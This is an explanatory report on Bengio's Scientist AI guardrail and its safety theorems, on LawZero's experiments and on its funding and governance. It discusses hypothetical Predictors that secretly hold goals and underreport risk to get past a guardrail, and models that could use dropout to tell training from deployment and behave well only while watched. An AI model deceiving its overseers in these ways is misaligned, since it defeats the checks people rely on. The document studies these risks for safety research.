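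The theorems limit how far a guardrail can underestimate harm, but not how far it can overestimate it. A simple theory may fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as dangerous. An operator who finds that a guardrail blocks most useful actions is likely to raise its risk limit or switch it off. Bengio and his co-authors suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions, which would give the guardrail evidence against theories that treat those actions as dangerous.

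### Guaranteed safe AI and the ARIA programme

The harm paper is part of a broader approach that Bengio and 16 co-authors had named three months earlier in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). They argue that developers of the most capable systems should have to give a quantitative guarantee of safety. They note that OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with better theory later reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade.

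A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a statement of which effects are acceptable, which society should ideally decide collectively.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that provides evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

In the harm paper, the theories form the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the guardrail is the verifier. The framework accepts guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. It also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes accurate with enough computing power. Bengio's approach aims for the last of these, so "guaranteed" is a weaker claim than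 it may seem. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the world model to cover every future effect that matters for safety, which is about as demanding as requiring the true theory to be on the list.

In August 2024 Bengio became scientific director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that David Dalrymple then directed. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), the programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Bengio was to give scientific and strategic advice, especially on two of the programme's three technical areas. One of these was meant to show that a gatekeeper could improve performance and reliability in safety-critical fields.

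Those two areas later changed the most. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that frontier AI advanced faster than the agency had projected. ARIA stopped investing in specialised AI systems for the programme and cancelled a second round of funding for uses such as energy and supply chains. The £59 million programme now focuses on cybersecurity and on open-source tools that help AI agents produce mathematically verified software. It is spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

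The new focus avoids some of the harm paper's difficulties because engineers can define precisely what a program should do. It also covers much less, since a program can meet its specification and still help someone do harm. Bengio's advice may have shaped the original plans, but the programme has not produced the general gatekeeper they described.

### What later work kept

Bengio and colleagues published "Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?" in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Bengio's later designs keep the idea of estimating each action's risk before allowing it, but use less of its mathematics.

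In their February 2025 plan for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues were still cautious, allowing for several readings of a safety rule and for errors in the neural network. If the network estimates the risk at 7 per cent but could be wrong by 5 points either way, the risk could be as high as 12 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 10 per cent should reject the action.

They acknowledged that training might miss a good theory, and compared the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Their partial remedy was to give the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses. The system could still miss the truth, but it would not overlook a theory scientists had already proposed.

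The July 2026 design no longer searches for a pessimistic theory, and the paper that describes it does not cite the 2024 results. Its guardrail uses the Predictor's overall estimate, which weights each theory by its posterior probability. Suppose the street has a 1 per cent chance of flooding if the valve stays shut. Opening the valve raises this estimate to 4.95 per cent, an increase of about 1.6 in log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it under a limit of 2. The 2024 rule would have blocked the action, because the cracked-pipe theory alone would give an increase of 5.

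An average is easier to estimate and less likely to block everything, which addresses two problems the 2024 paper left open. However, more probable theories can again outweigh a correct warning from an improbable one. Developers could compensate by lowering the limit, but this would also block more actions that are not very dangerous under any theory. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the posterior rather than the truth. They treat whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question.

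## The 2026 argument that training would not produce a dangerous system

The guardrail is only as reliable as the Predictor's estimates of harm. If the Predictor developed a goal of its own during training, it could report low risks for actions that served the goal, and the guardrail would allow them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor. They prove that the probability is at most the product of two quantities. They have not measured either quantity, but they give reasons to expect the product to be tiny.

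In *The Scientist AI* (2026), Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues outline the argument without mathematics. Developers start with a network whose weights are random, so it has neither the intelligence nor the consistency to pursue a goal. They train it towards the Bayesian posterior, which has no preferences about the future. The danger is that real training, which stops short of the posterior, might produce a network that is already capable and has acquired a goal by accident.

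### What honesty and consequence invariance mean

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated, fair and not strategic. An answer may depend only on the prior, the data and the type of model, not on the effects it would have on the world. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. If every record of a bridge wrongly describes it as sound, an honest Predictor will rate it as probably safe. A dishonest one might have evidence that the bridge would collapse but report a low risk to keep traffic moving.

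Consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards a prediction for its effects, is meant to discourage that kind of dishonesty. In practice, the rule also forbids penalizing a prediction for its effects or choosing between Predictors on that basis, even when the effects are only ones that people expect or want. The paper also states the rule mathematically, as a test of whether training would behave the same way if someone relabelled the future.

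Suppose a city will award a contract by a fair lottery between two firms, North and South. If we swap the two names in every statement about the future, the past stays the same and each future is as probable as its swapped version. Any Predictor then has a twin that gives the same answers with the names swapped. Consequence-invariant training has to treat the twins alike. Training that rewarded Predictors for helping North to win would favour one twin over the other, so it would fail this requirement.

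Bengio and his co-authors prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but they also point out gaps in the protection it gives. The swap works only between futures that are equally probable given the past, so it would not apply if North were the favourite. The symmetry also does not rule out a goal that looks the same after the swap, such as getting the lottery cancelled. They add that outsiders could hardly verify the mathematical property by watching a system's answers, and they leave its exact relation to the practical rule for future work.

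### Dangerous Predictors and loss bands

People must first choose a harmful event, H, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server or one company gaining more than a set share of the world's computing power. The paper then compares the probability of H under the exact posterior if the system answers questions behind its guardrail with the probability if it withholds every answer. A Predictor is dangerous if answering raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A<sub>safe</sub>.

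For example, if H has a probability of 0.1 per cent when the system stays silent and 3 per cent when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 3.4. If A<sub>safe</sub>, the separate limit on everything the system releases over time, is 2, this Predictor is dangerous. The definition depends only on effects, so a Predictor can be dangerous without having a goal.

The next step is to group Predictors by how far they are from the posterior. Training measures this distance with a number called the loss, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the answers get worse. A loss band is the set of all Predictors whose loss falls in the same narrow range, such as 0.30 to 0.31. Predictors in one band are about equally inaccurate overall, but they make different mistakes. The argument depends on how many of them make the particular mistakes that would let H happen.

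R<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the weights are random. C<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any band.

### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 5.26, says that at every step of training:

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub>

The argument assumes that a finite C<sub>bad</sub> exists for the chosen event and limit, and that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that random weights had no chance of producing.

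The proof takes a weighted average over the bands. Suppose there are three bands and training multiplies the dangerous share of each by at most 50:

| Loss band | Chance that training is in this band | Dangerous share with random weights | Highest dangerous share in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 1 in a million | 50 in a million |
| Middle | 30% | 4 in a million | 200 in a million |
| Low | 60% | 2 in a million | 100 in a million |

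The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.1 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.6 × 100, or 125 in a million. The theorem applies the worst band's limit to every band, which gives 50 × 4, or 200 in a million. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so this limit holds however training is spread across the bands.

The proof does not use consequence invariance, but that property is a reason to expect C<sub>bad</sub> to be modest, because training that gets no information about consequences cannot directly search for dangerous Predictors. If C<sub>bad</sub> were a million in the example above, the theorem would give an upper bound of 4 on the probability, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

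R<sub>shell</sub> is also hard to judge. The low-loss bands contain only the rare networks with random weights that predict about as well as a trained network. Nearly all random networks predict badly and seem unable to carry out a complicated plan, but that is no reassurance about these exceptions, which are competent by definition. Bengio and colleagues recognise that they need the stronger claim that dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss. Nobody can check this by generating random networks, because practically none would fall in the low-loss bands.

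### Why dangerous mistakes might be rare

The case for a small R<sub>shell</sub> is that serious harm would take many mistakes that fit together. Suppose a Predictor answers 1,000 yes-or-no safety questions and gets exactly 10 wrong. All Predictors with 10 errors form one loss band. A harmful plan has five steps, and the guardrail will allow it only if the Predictor wrongly calls each step safe. If every set of 10 errors is equally common in the band, the share of Predictors that make all five of these errors is:

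(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>

That is about 3 in 100 billion. If the plan needed only one error, the share would be 1 in 100.

The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. The guardrail would have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 people. If 1 per cent of the Predictors in a band would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

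Both calculations assume that errors are almost independent of one another. The authors note that the theorem doesn't assume this, because R<sub>shell</sub> is defined as the true share, however the errors are related. But the argument that R<sub>shell</sub> is tiny requires many of the errors to be at least partly independent, and a neural network uses the same weights to answer every question. A network that was poor at connecting conversations held weeks apart could underestimate the danger of all 10,000 replies. That one weakness would be enough without a hidden goal, and it might be fairly common in its band.

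An appendix to the paper deals with this more carefully. It counts the number of *independent* errors that a harm requires and limits the dangerous share of each band by the exponential of four terms:

training's accidental help + bias in the random start + number of harmful patterns − rarity

Suppose these four terms are 10, 5, 15 and 100. The exponent is then −70, so the dangerous share is at most about 4 × 10<sup>−31</sup>. If training's accidental help were 90 instead of 10, the exponent would be +10 and the limit would be useless. The authors expect the first three terms to grow with the complexity of the harm, and the rarity term to grow with the enormous number of questions a Predictor can answer.

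They prove that rarity grows in this way for an idealised case, in which the errors of Predictors in a band point in uniformly random directions. With 1,000 possible directions, 10 of them relevant to the harm, an average Predictor has 1 per cent of its squared error in those 10. By their formula, the chance that a Predictor has 10 per cent or more there is below 1 in 10<sup>31</sup>. Real networks do not spread their errors so evenly. They acknowledge that the rarity could "collapse" if the harmful errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot without raising its loss.

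Random initialization may help a little. If developers set up the untrained network to give probabilities close to 50 per cent, it will greatly overestimate the probability of rare harms, whereas a dangerous Predictor has to underestimate it.

### What is proved and what is left out

The paper keeps the words "theorem" and "proposition" for results that follow from its definitions and assumptions, and uses "claim" and "argument" for the rest. The main steps have a different standing:

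| Statement | Standing |
|---|---|
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C<sub>bad</sub> × R<sub>shell</sub> | Proved, given a finite C<sub>bad</sub> |
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Argued, with a proof of rarity for an idealised case |
| Training adds little to their share | Argued |
| The network approaches the posterior with more computing power | Assumed |
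| The network understands what factual statements mean | Assumed, with proposed tests |
| A guardrail using the exact posterior would be safe enough | Assumed |

Readers who doubt that C<sub>bad</sub> is small can fall back on a simpler result. If the last and third-last statements in the table are true, the system becomes safe as training approaches the posterior. But training never fully reaches the posterior, so this result does not cover any Predictor that developers can release.

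The theorem covers harm that the Predictor itself adds. It does not cover a person who uses honest answers to plan a crime, or an isolated mistake caused by too little data or computing power. Nor does it cover hazards that the data do not reveal. If no trial has recorded a drug's fatal side effect, the posterior probability of that effect may be near zero, and a Predictor that approves the drug would still count as safe. The theorem also excludes agents built on the Predictor, questions written to trick it, data chosen to steer it, and groups of interacting Predictors.

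LawZero announced the paper in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which reports most of these limits and calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions". The announcement also says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", but the paper supports a narrower claim, that training for accuracy also discourages coordinated deception. Users would still face a trade-off, since a stricter guardrail withholds more correct answers.

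Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that this mathematical work was the main reason for his growing optimism, and spoke of a "vanishingly small probability" that the AI would do harm of its own accord. The theorem gives no figure for that probability, but it specifies the two quantities that critics would have to show are large.

### Predictions that come true because of the Predictor

Forecasts can change the events they describe, so a Predictor might learn to make self-fulfilling ones. The design is meant to prevent this by using only hypothetical questions in training, such as how likely a bank would be to fail if the system announced a 90 per cent chance of its failure. The question fixes the announced figure, so the Predictor gets no credit for choosing one that causes a panic and comes true.

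The system will never make most of these announcements, so nobody will observe what would have followed. In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues call answering such questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which a forecast affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. That could teach the network that forecasts can change outcomes, but it might not teach it to predict a bank run, which depends on how thousands of people react to a source they have learned to trust.

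### Goals hidden in a good predictor

Contextualization is meant to stop the Predictor from adopting the goals of the people whose text it reads. But a network could still develop a goal without copying anyone. A discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* contains a strong version of this objection. One commenter pointed out that developers normally fit a predictor to past observations, which gives it no reason to change the world. The reply was that the best-fitting model is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

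In the theorem's terms, this objection is that dangerous Predictors are more common among the accurate ones. The paper answers that a goal does no harm until the Predictor acts on it by underestimating risks, which moves the Predictor further from the posterior and raises its loss. The same applies if the data suggest that a hidden schemer exists somewhere in the world. An honest Predictor would include the schemer's likely crimes in its estimates, which would make the guardrail stricter.

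However, the penalty for a few well-chosen false answers could be very small. Suppose safety questions make up 5 per cent of the training weight, and a harmful plan needs false answers to 1 in 10,000 of them. Those answers account for 5 millionths of the total weight. The paper requires developers to give safety questions a minimum weight but sets no figure. With a penalty this small, the argument relies mainly on such patterns of false answers being rare.

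The Explainer offers some further protection, because a false explanation would tend to produce inconsistent probabilities, which training penalises. But a network may also hold knowledge that it cannot express in words. Researchers call the general problem eliciting latent knowledge, and the paper describes its solution as partial.

### Selection by developers and the limits of engineering

Developers can also select a Predictor outside of training. Suppose a company tries several versions with customers and keeps the one that sells best. If customers prefer reassuring forecasts, the company has selected a Predictor for its effects, even though the training used no reward. The paper forbids this and allows developers to compare versions only on fixed data.

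Choosing once among finished versions probably adds little danger if the rest of the argument is right. Picking one of 100 Predictors can multiply the chance of getting a dangerous one by at most 100, so a chance of 1 in a trillion would become at most 1 in 10 billion. Reinforcement learning is a much stronger form of selection, because it adjusts the weights after each round of feedback. The concern would also grow if a company built each new version from the one it last chose.

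Read strictly, the rule also creates a problem for safety work. A company that discarded a Predictor because it had caused an accident would be selecting on consequences. The company could instead record the accident in the next dataset or tighten the guardrail, but few companies or regulators would want the old Predictor to stay in use in the meantime.

Developers also have to turn the mathematical property into working code. One proposal is to train the Predictor's explanations of the past separately from its forecasts, and to prevent forecast errors from changing the explanations. Otherwise, the network might adopt a false account of the past because it led to convenient predictions. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this separation meets their formal requirement, which they describe as strong and may later relax. Wiblin reports that critics expect the approach to be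 less technically solid in practice, which is a reasonable doubt given this gap between the requirement and the code.

### Models that notice changes to their own processing

LawZero's main published experiment tested whether existing language models can tell that someone has interfered with their activations, the numbers that a model's layers pass on as it processes text. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. According to LawZero's summary, the first version of the study used models with 8 to 32 billion weights from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The revised version covers eight models with up to 36 billion weights.

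The researchers showed a model one or more sentences and disturbed its activations while it read one of them. They used either dropout, which sets a random selection of activations to zero and scales up the rest, or Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each activation. The model then had to answer a two-option question without first writing out any reasoning. Each experiment had at least 1,000 trials. Developers sometimes use dropout in training to make a network more robust, then turn it off when people use the model.

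| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Say which of two sentences was disturbed | All eight models reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100% |
| Say whether a single sentence was disturbed | "Yes" at most 12.6% of the time with no disturbance; at full strength, at least 66% for dropout and 95.9% for noise in most models |
| Say whether it was dropout or noise | Only two Qwen models improved for both kinds as the disturbance grew |
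| Learn the difference from labelled examples | Most models improved, and three averaged over 75% |

To check whether a disturbed model would simply favour the disturbed sentence whatever the question, the researchers also asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. The models still answered at least 95 per cent correctly at the strengths used in the later tests. The researchers also asked unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the disturbances did not make the models generally more likely to answer "yes".

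The third task's result is the most surprising but also the weakest. One of the two successful models, Qwen3-32B, was strongly biased towards answering "dropout", and correctly named noise only 4.4 per cent of the time at the lowest strength and 14.5 per cent at the highest. When the researchers called the options "masking" and "jitter" instead, the bias largely disappeared, and the model identified noise up to 86.7 per cent of the time. None of 50 pairs of unrelated labels produced the same pattern. According to their developers' technical reports, the models had not been trained with either disturbance. The researchers could not explain how the models connected the words to what was happening inside them.

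The study concerns a related danger, that a model could use dropout as a sign that it is in training, behave well until the sign disappears, and then behave differently. It does not test the theorem itself, because none of the models was a Scientist AI Predictor and the researchers did not measure loss bands, harm or consequence invariance. The experiment shows that models can detect such a sign, but not that any model acts on it, and many recent models are trained without dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues cite stronger evidence of the general problem from Anthropic, which reported that its recent models could tell training from deployment.

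The danger bears on one of the theorem's premises, that a Predictor is a fixed rule that gives the same answer to the same question in training and in use. If developers trained a Predictor with dropout and then turned dropout off, the training loss might not describe the system they released. They could avoid this particular problem by training without dropout.

### Whether anyone has built a Predictor

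By November 2026, LawZero had not published an evaluation of a trained Predictor, and its list of research did not include one. In March, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scales, so LawZero may have prototypes it has not described. In September, Lu and Bengio still presented Scientist AI as a set of design requirements. Be Giant's 10 November magazine feature, *How to keep AI in check?*, also describes a system that researchers are still building.

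Researchers elsewhere have begun to examine whether a model's direct answers agree with its averages over possible explanations, as the Predictor's should. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current frontier models already meet this standard without special training when they must infer the hidden fact from evidence. It notes that earlier studies found language models breaking simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. Such tests concern a Predictor's accuracy, and a model could pass them all and still be dangerous, or fail them because of harmless confusion.

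Bengio and colleagues propose more direct tests of the safety argument. Researchers would train many Predictors from different random starts, group them into bands by loss and search each band for dangerous ones. They could also check whether any information available to the training algorithm, such as the size of its weight updates, helps identify the dangerous Predictors in a band. If it does, training could favor them by accident, and C<sub>bad</sub> might be large. To test the accuracy argument, they suggest checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers when a question is translated or when one statement implies another.

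These tests could refute the argument more easily than confirm it. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would show that R<sub>shell</sub> or C<sub>bad</sub> is too large. But if researchers trained 1,000 Predictors and found none dangerous, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.3 per cent. The rates in the paper's examples are far too low to establish by counting, so support for them would still have to come from theory.

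## Founding and funding LawZero

Testing Bengio's safety argument takes researchers and a lot of computing power, and he founded LawZero to provide both. By July 2026 the Montreal nonprofit had roughly 40 employees, and in September Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to it. The idea dates from 2023, when Bengio proposed an international network of public-interest AI laboratories. LawZero is a single laboratory, and several of the safeguards he designed for the network required more than one.

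### The 2023 plan for a network of laboratories

Bengio wanted a "Plan B" in case regulation failed. He expected some countries to have weak laws, companies and armies to neglect safety when competing, and criminals to ignore the rules. In September 2023, he therefore called for research on defensive AI systems that could protect people against a rogue one, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023). He had outlined the idea to a US advisory committee the month before.

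Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* would have several laboratories in different democracies do the work. The aim was to avoid both a single point of failure and an excessive concentration of power. If one laboratory lost control of a system, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength. The laboratories could also try different methods and share what they learned. An umbrella organisation would set safety standards for all of them and could pool computing power and part of the money.

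Each laboratory would be an independent nonprofit funded mostly by governments. Bengio admitted that a company could probably raise money faster, but argued that its investors would want a growing share of the market and that it would have a reason to hide discoveries from other laboratories. His example, which later applied to his own design, was that a company would be tempted to build agents because an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses.

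Public money was also risky, since a government might want to use the results to dominate other countries or its opponents at home. Bengio proposed that democracies negotiate the funding together and that the laboratories' rules forbid using AI to seek military or economic dominance. His own regulatory proposals made such rules more important, because if governments licensed only a few organisations to work with the most dangerous systems, whoever controlled those organisations could become too powerful.

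He also wanted the laboratories to keep many of their defensive methods secret, so that criminals or a rogue AI could not plan around them. LawZero has instead published its main designs and proofs. Publishing seems the better choice for now, because outsiders can look for mistakes in the safety argument and nobody yet relies on a Scientist AI guardrail. The choice will be harder once someone does, because attackers will then want to defeat it.

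### The launch at Mila

Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that Bengio began the work that became LawZero in the spring of 2024. Mila first hosted the project. LawZero (2025) announced its launch on 3 June 2025 with more than 15 researchers, and Mila became its operating partner.

LawZero and Mila are still close. LawZero's office is on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and many of its researchers have ties to the institute. Catherine Saine, who runs LawZero's operations, worked at Mila until late 2025. Starting inside Mila probably saved Bengio a year or more of finding premises and staff. It also meant that he recruited largely from people who already knew him and his ideas, which helps more with building a design than with finding its flaws.

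Bengio chose a nonprofit for the reasons he had given in 2023. A nonprofit has no shareholders who can demand a profit, although it can still sell things. LawZero plans to develop a product but has not decided what. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product.

Sales would still bring some commercial pressure. If LawZero came to depend on that revenue to pay salaries, it would be tempted to choose between Predictors by how well they sold, even though its own safety argument rules out choosing them that way.

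### The board and the two presidents

In January 2026 LawZero (2026) named a board of six. Its chair is Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The other members are:

- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former judge of California's Supreme Court
- the historian Yuval Noah Harari
- Sir John Rose, who ran the engineering company Rolls-Royce for 15 years
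- Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive
- Bengio himself

The former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven became the first member of a separate advisory council. Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand, joined him in March. According to LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026), council members are unpaid.

These people can give LawZero access to governments and large companies, which suits the priorities it gave them for the year of raising money, securing computing power and expanding abroad. They are less well placed to judge the science. Judging by the biographies LawZero published, Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board. The other five can question delays, but they would need outside advice to tell whether contextualization works or whether a competing method deserves the money more.

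Two of the six directors also have roles at Mila, which Pisano runs and Bengio advises. Pisano also helped Bengio revise the 2023 essay. If LawZero and Mila negotiated over rent or shared staff, both directors would have interests on each side. Boards usually ask members in that position to abstain.

Bengio's essay had called for binding rules against using the technology for military or economic dominance. When LawZero announced the board, it said the directors and advisers would oversee strategy and keep the organisation true to its mission, but it did not describe such a rule. The rule would matter most if LawZero succeeded, because governments and companies would then have much more reason to want control of its work.

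Bengio was LawZero's sole president at the launch. By January 2026 he shared the post with Ramadori, who had previously run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to save energy in buildings. LawZero said Bengio would lead the science and Ramadori would handle operations and strategy. The arrangement makes sense for a founder who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs a UN panel and campaigns for new laws. Ramadori's main tasks at first were to expand the technical team and raise more donations. LawZero later hired Iulian Serban, who has published more than 40 research papers, as senior director of research and development.

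The staff grew to about 30 by February 2026 and about 40 by July. Ramadori hoped to reach 100 within another year and well over 300 eventually. Reaching 100 in that time would require adding five people a month, compared with about two a month that spring.

### What donors and governments have promised and paid

LawZero has announced money or computing power from five sources, but it has given figures for only some of them.

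| Date | Source | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First donors | About US$30 million | Raised by the launch |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed | Grant awarded; total raised passed US$35 million |
| February 2026 | Government of Canada | No figure | Letter of intent |
| July 2026 | Nvidia | Value undisclosed | Donated computing |
| September 2026 | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million | Commitment |

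LawZero's first donors included the Future of Life Institute, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences. McIntyre (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches research group to build safer AI agents*, reported a total of US$30 million. Be Giant later wrote that LawZero had started with $40 million, without specifying the currency. This is almost certainly the same money in Canadian dollars, since US$30 million was then worth about C$41 million.

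LawZero (2025) announced the Gates Foundation's grant for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms on 25 August 2025, but did not disclose the amount. According to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, LawZero had by then raised more than US$35 million in total. That was roughly US$5 million more than in June, though the increase may not all have come from the foundation. The total may also include grant instalments that LawZero had not yet received.

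Canada's support began with a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced the letter in New Delhi on 19 February (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). He gave no amount, although the press reported talks about more than $100 million. The letter probably led to Canada's share of the September commitment, so it should not count as a separate sum.

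On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that it had received computing resources from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. LawZero planned to use them to train and test parts of Scientist AI at scale. It did not say how many chips it could use or for how long.

The largest commitment came on 16 September, when Canada and Germany announced joint funding at a Montreal conference. LawZero (2026) put it at "up to" C$300 million, or about US$220 million at the mid-2025 exchange rate. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that LawZero had "secured" the money, which is too strong because the governments may pay less than the maximum. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, also gave C$300 million as the upper limit, but did not say how much each country would pay or when.

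The governments' money will pay for more researchers and high-capacity computing infrastructure. Part of that infrastructure will be in Canada, where LawZero is working with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. With its own machines, LawZero could schedule long training runs without depending on donated computing time. However, chips age quickly, and a large purchase in the first year could leave it with outdated equipment before it is ready to train its most ambitious model. LawZero also plans to open an office in Berlin.

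### Free of shareholders but dependent on states and a chip maker

LawZero said at its launch that being a nonprofit would insulate it from "market and government pressures". Nonprofit status protects it from shareholder pressure, but no legal form can protect an organisation from pressure by its main funder. Donors had given about C$48 million by August 2025. If Canada and Germany pay the full C$300 million, they will have supplied about 86 per cent of LawZero's publicly reported funding.

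Solomon said Canada's investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help build AI safely "on Canadian terms". LawZero describes its technology as a global public good. These aims are compatible while the work consists of research papers and prototypes. They could conflict if LawZero built something valuable and a Canadian minister wanted Canadian companies to have it first, or if either country's armed forces wanted to use it.

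Funding from two governments is safer than funding from one, and it partly follows the 2023 plan for joint funding by democracies. Canada or Germany could still change its priorities after an election. Either could also narrow its support for Scientist AI before paying the full amount, as ARIA narrowed its Safeguarded AI programme when frontier models advanced faster than expected.

The funding also complicates Bengio's role as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Germany nominates an expert to the panel that advises the report, and it now funds his laboratory. Stronger evidence that AI is dangerous also strengthens the case for funding LawZero. The report's many writers and reviewers make it hard for him to tilt the conclusions, and he had argued that AI was dangerous long before LawZero existed. Even so, readers of the report should know about the connection.

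Nvidia's interests are harder to reconcile with Bengio's. It earns money when AI companies buy more chips, while Bengio wants governments to stop those companies from training stronger models until they can show the models are safe. He called for that at the UN Security Council two months after the donation, so there is no sign that it softened his position. The practical risk is that LawZero could come to rely on computing power that Nvidia is free to withdraw. The governments' money should reduce that risk, though LawZero would probably still use Nvidia's chips.

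Raising the same sum from investors would have created a more direct conflict, because they would expect a return and the quickest way to earn one would be to build the agents customers already want. Public money looks like the better choice for LawZero's purpose, but LawZero lacks the protection Bengio proposed in 2023, a published agreement between the funders not to use the research for national advantage.

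### One research programme or several

LawZero's budget also depends heavily on one person's scientific judgement. In 2023 Bengio argued that research does best when independent groups try different approaches. LawZero has several possible products, but all of them are based on Scientist AI.

A simple calculation shows what a wider range of projects could offer. Suppose that a funder can choose between ten safety projects, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

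1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65

A single project with all the money would need a 65 per cent chance of success to match that. ARIA's current programme is closer to the first approach, with £22 million spread over eight projects. At the same average of about £2.75 million, C$300 million would pay for some 60 projects.

However, the calculation makes the portfolio look better than it is, because safety projects can fail for the same reason, such as a change in how companies train their models. Testing some ideas also takes a minimum amount of money. The Predictor, the Explainer and the software that contextualizes the data have to work together, and researchers might learn little about a large model from an experiment on a small one. A project with a tenth of the money could therefore have much less than a tenth of the chance of success. AI companies and universities are also working on other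 approaches, so Canada and Germany are adding a concentrated investment to a field that already has some variety.

The case for concentration depends on someone being willing to stop if the results are bad. Bengio has committed the rest of his career to this problem, has become very confident in this solution, and leads the science at LawZero. An outside scientific committee with access to unpublished results could advise the board and the two governments on whether to continue. Its review would also make a later success more convincing.

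### Too late and too expensive

Critics have told Rob Wiblin that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter and cost too much to match the leading models. LawZero's budget is small next to the valuations of other AI developers. According to Patriquin, OpenAI was valued at US$852 billion in March 2026, nearly 4,000 times the maximum that Canada and Germany have committed. Cohere, a much smaller Canadian developer, was valued at US$6.8 billion, about 31 times that maximum.

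A valuation is what investors think a company is worth. It can be far larger than the company's annual spending, but it indicates how easily the company can raise money. OpenAI could in principle raise the equivalent of the whole C$300 million by selling new shares worth less than 0.03 per cent of the company.

The governments' full commitment would pay for two training runs at US$100 million each, with about US$20 million left over. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, used that training cost to single out the largest models. LawZero also has to pay its staff. If each employee cost C$250,000 a year, a team of 100 would cost C$25 million a year and a team of 300 would cost C$75 million. The larger team alone would use up C$300 million in four years.

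LawZero is also short of time. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. Bengio's 2023 forecast for human-level AI starts in August 2028. If that earliest date were right, LawZero would have 8 to 19 months after the demonstration to get the technology into use. Models also improve quickly. At the rate of progress that the International AI Safety Report found in October 2025, a guardrail built on a year-old model would have to check software tasks more than six times as long as those the older model could complete.

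Bengio's reply, which he gave to Wiblin, is that LawZero can adapt an existing language model with further training, at far less cost than building one from scratch, and use it first as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Saine described the same plan to Patriquin, adding that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their systems. LawZero might later build an entirely new model that could compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

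This answers much of the objection about cost. LawZero would need enough computing power to show that its method works and improves with scale, and a larger company could then pay to apply it to a frontier model. LawZero has already run experiments on open models from three families that others paid to train.

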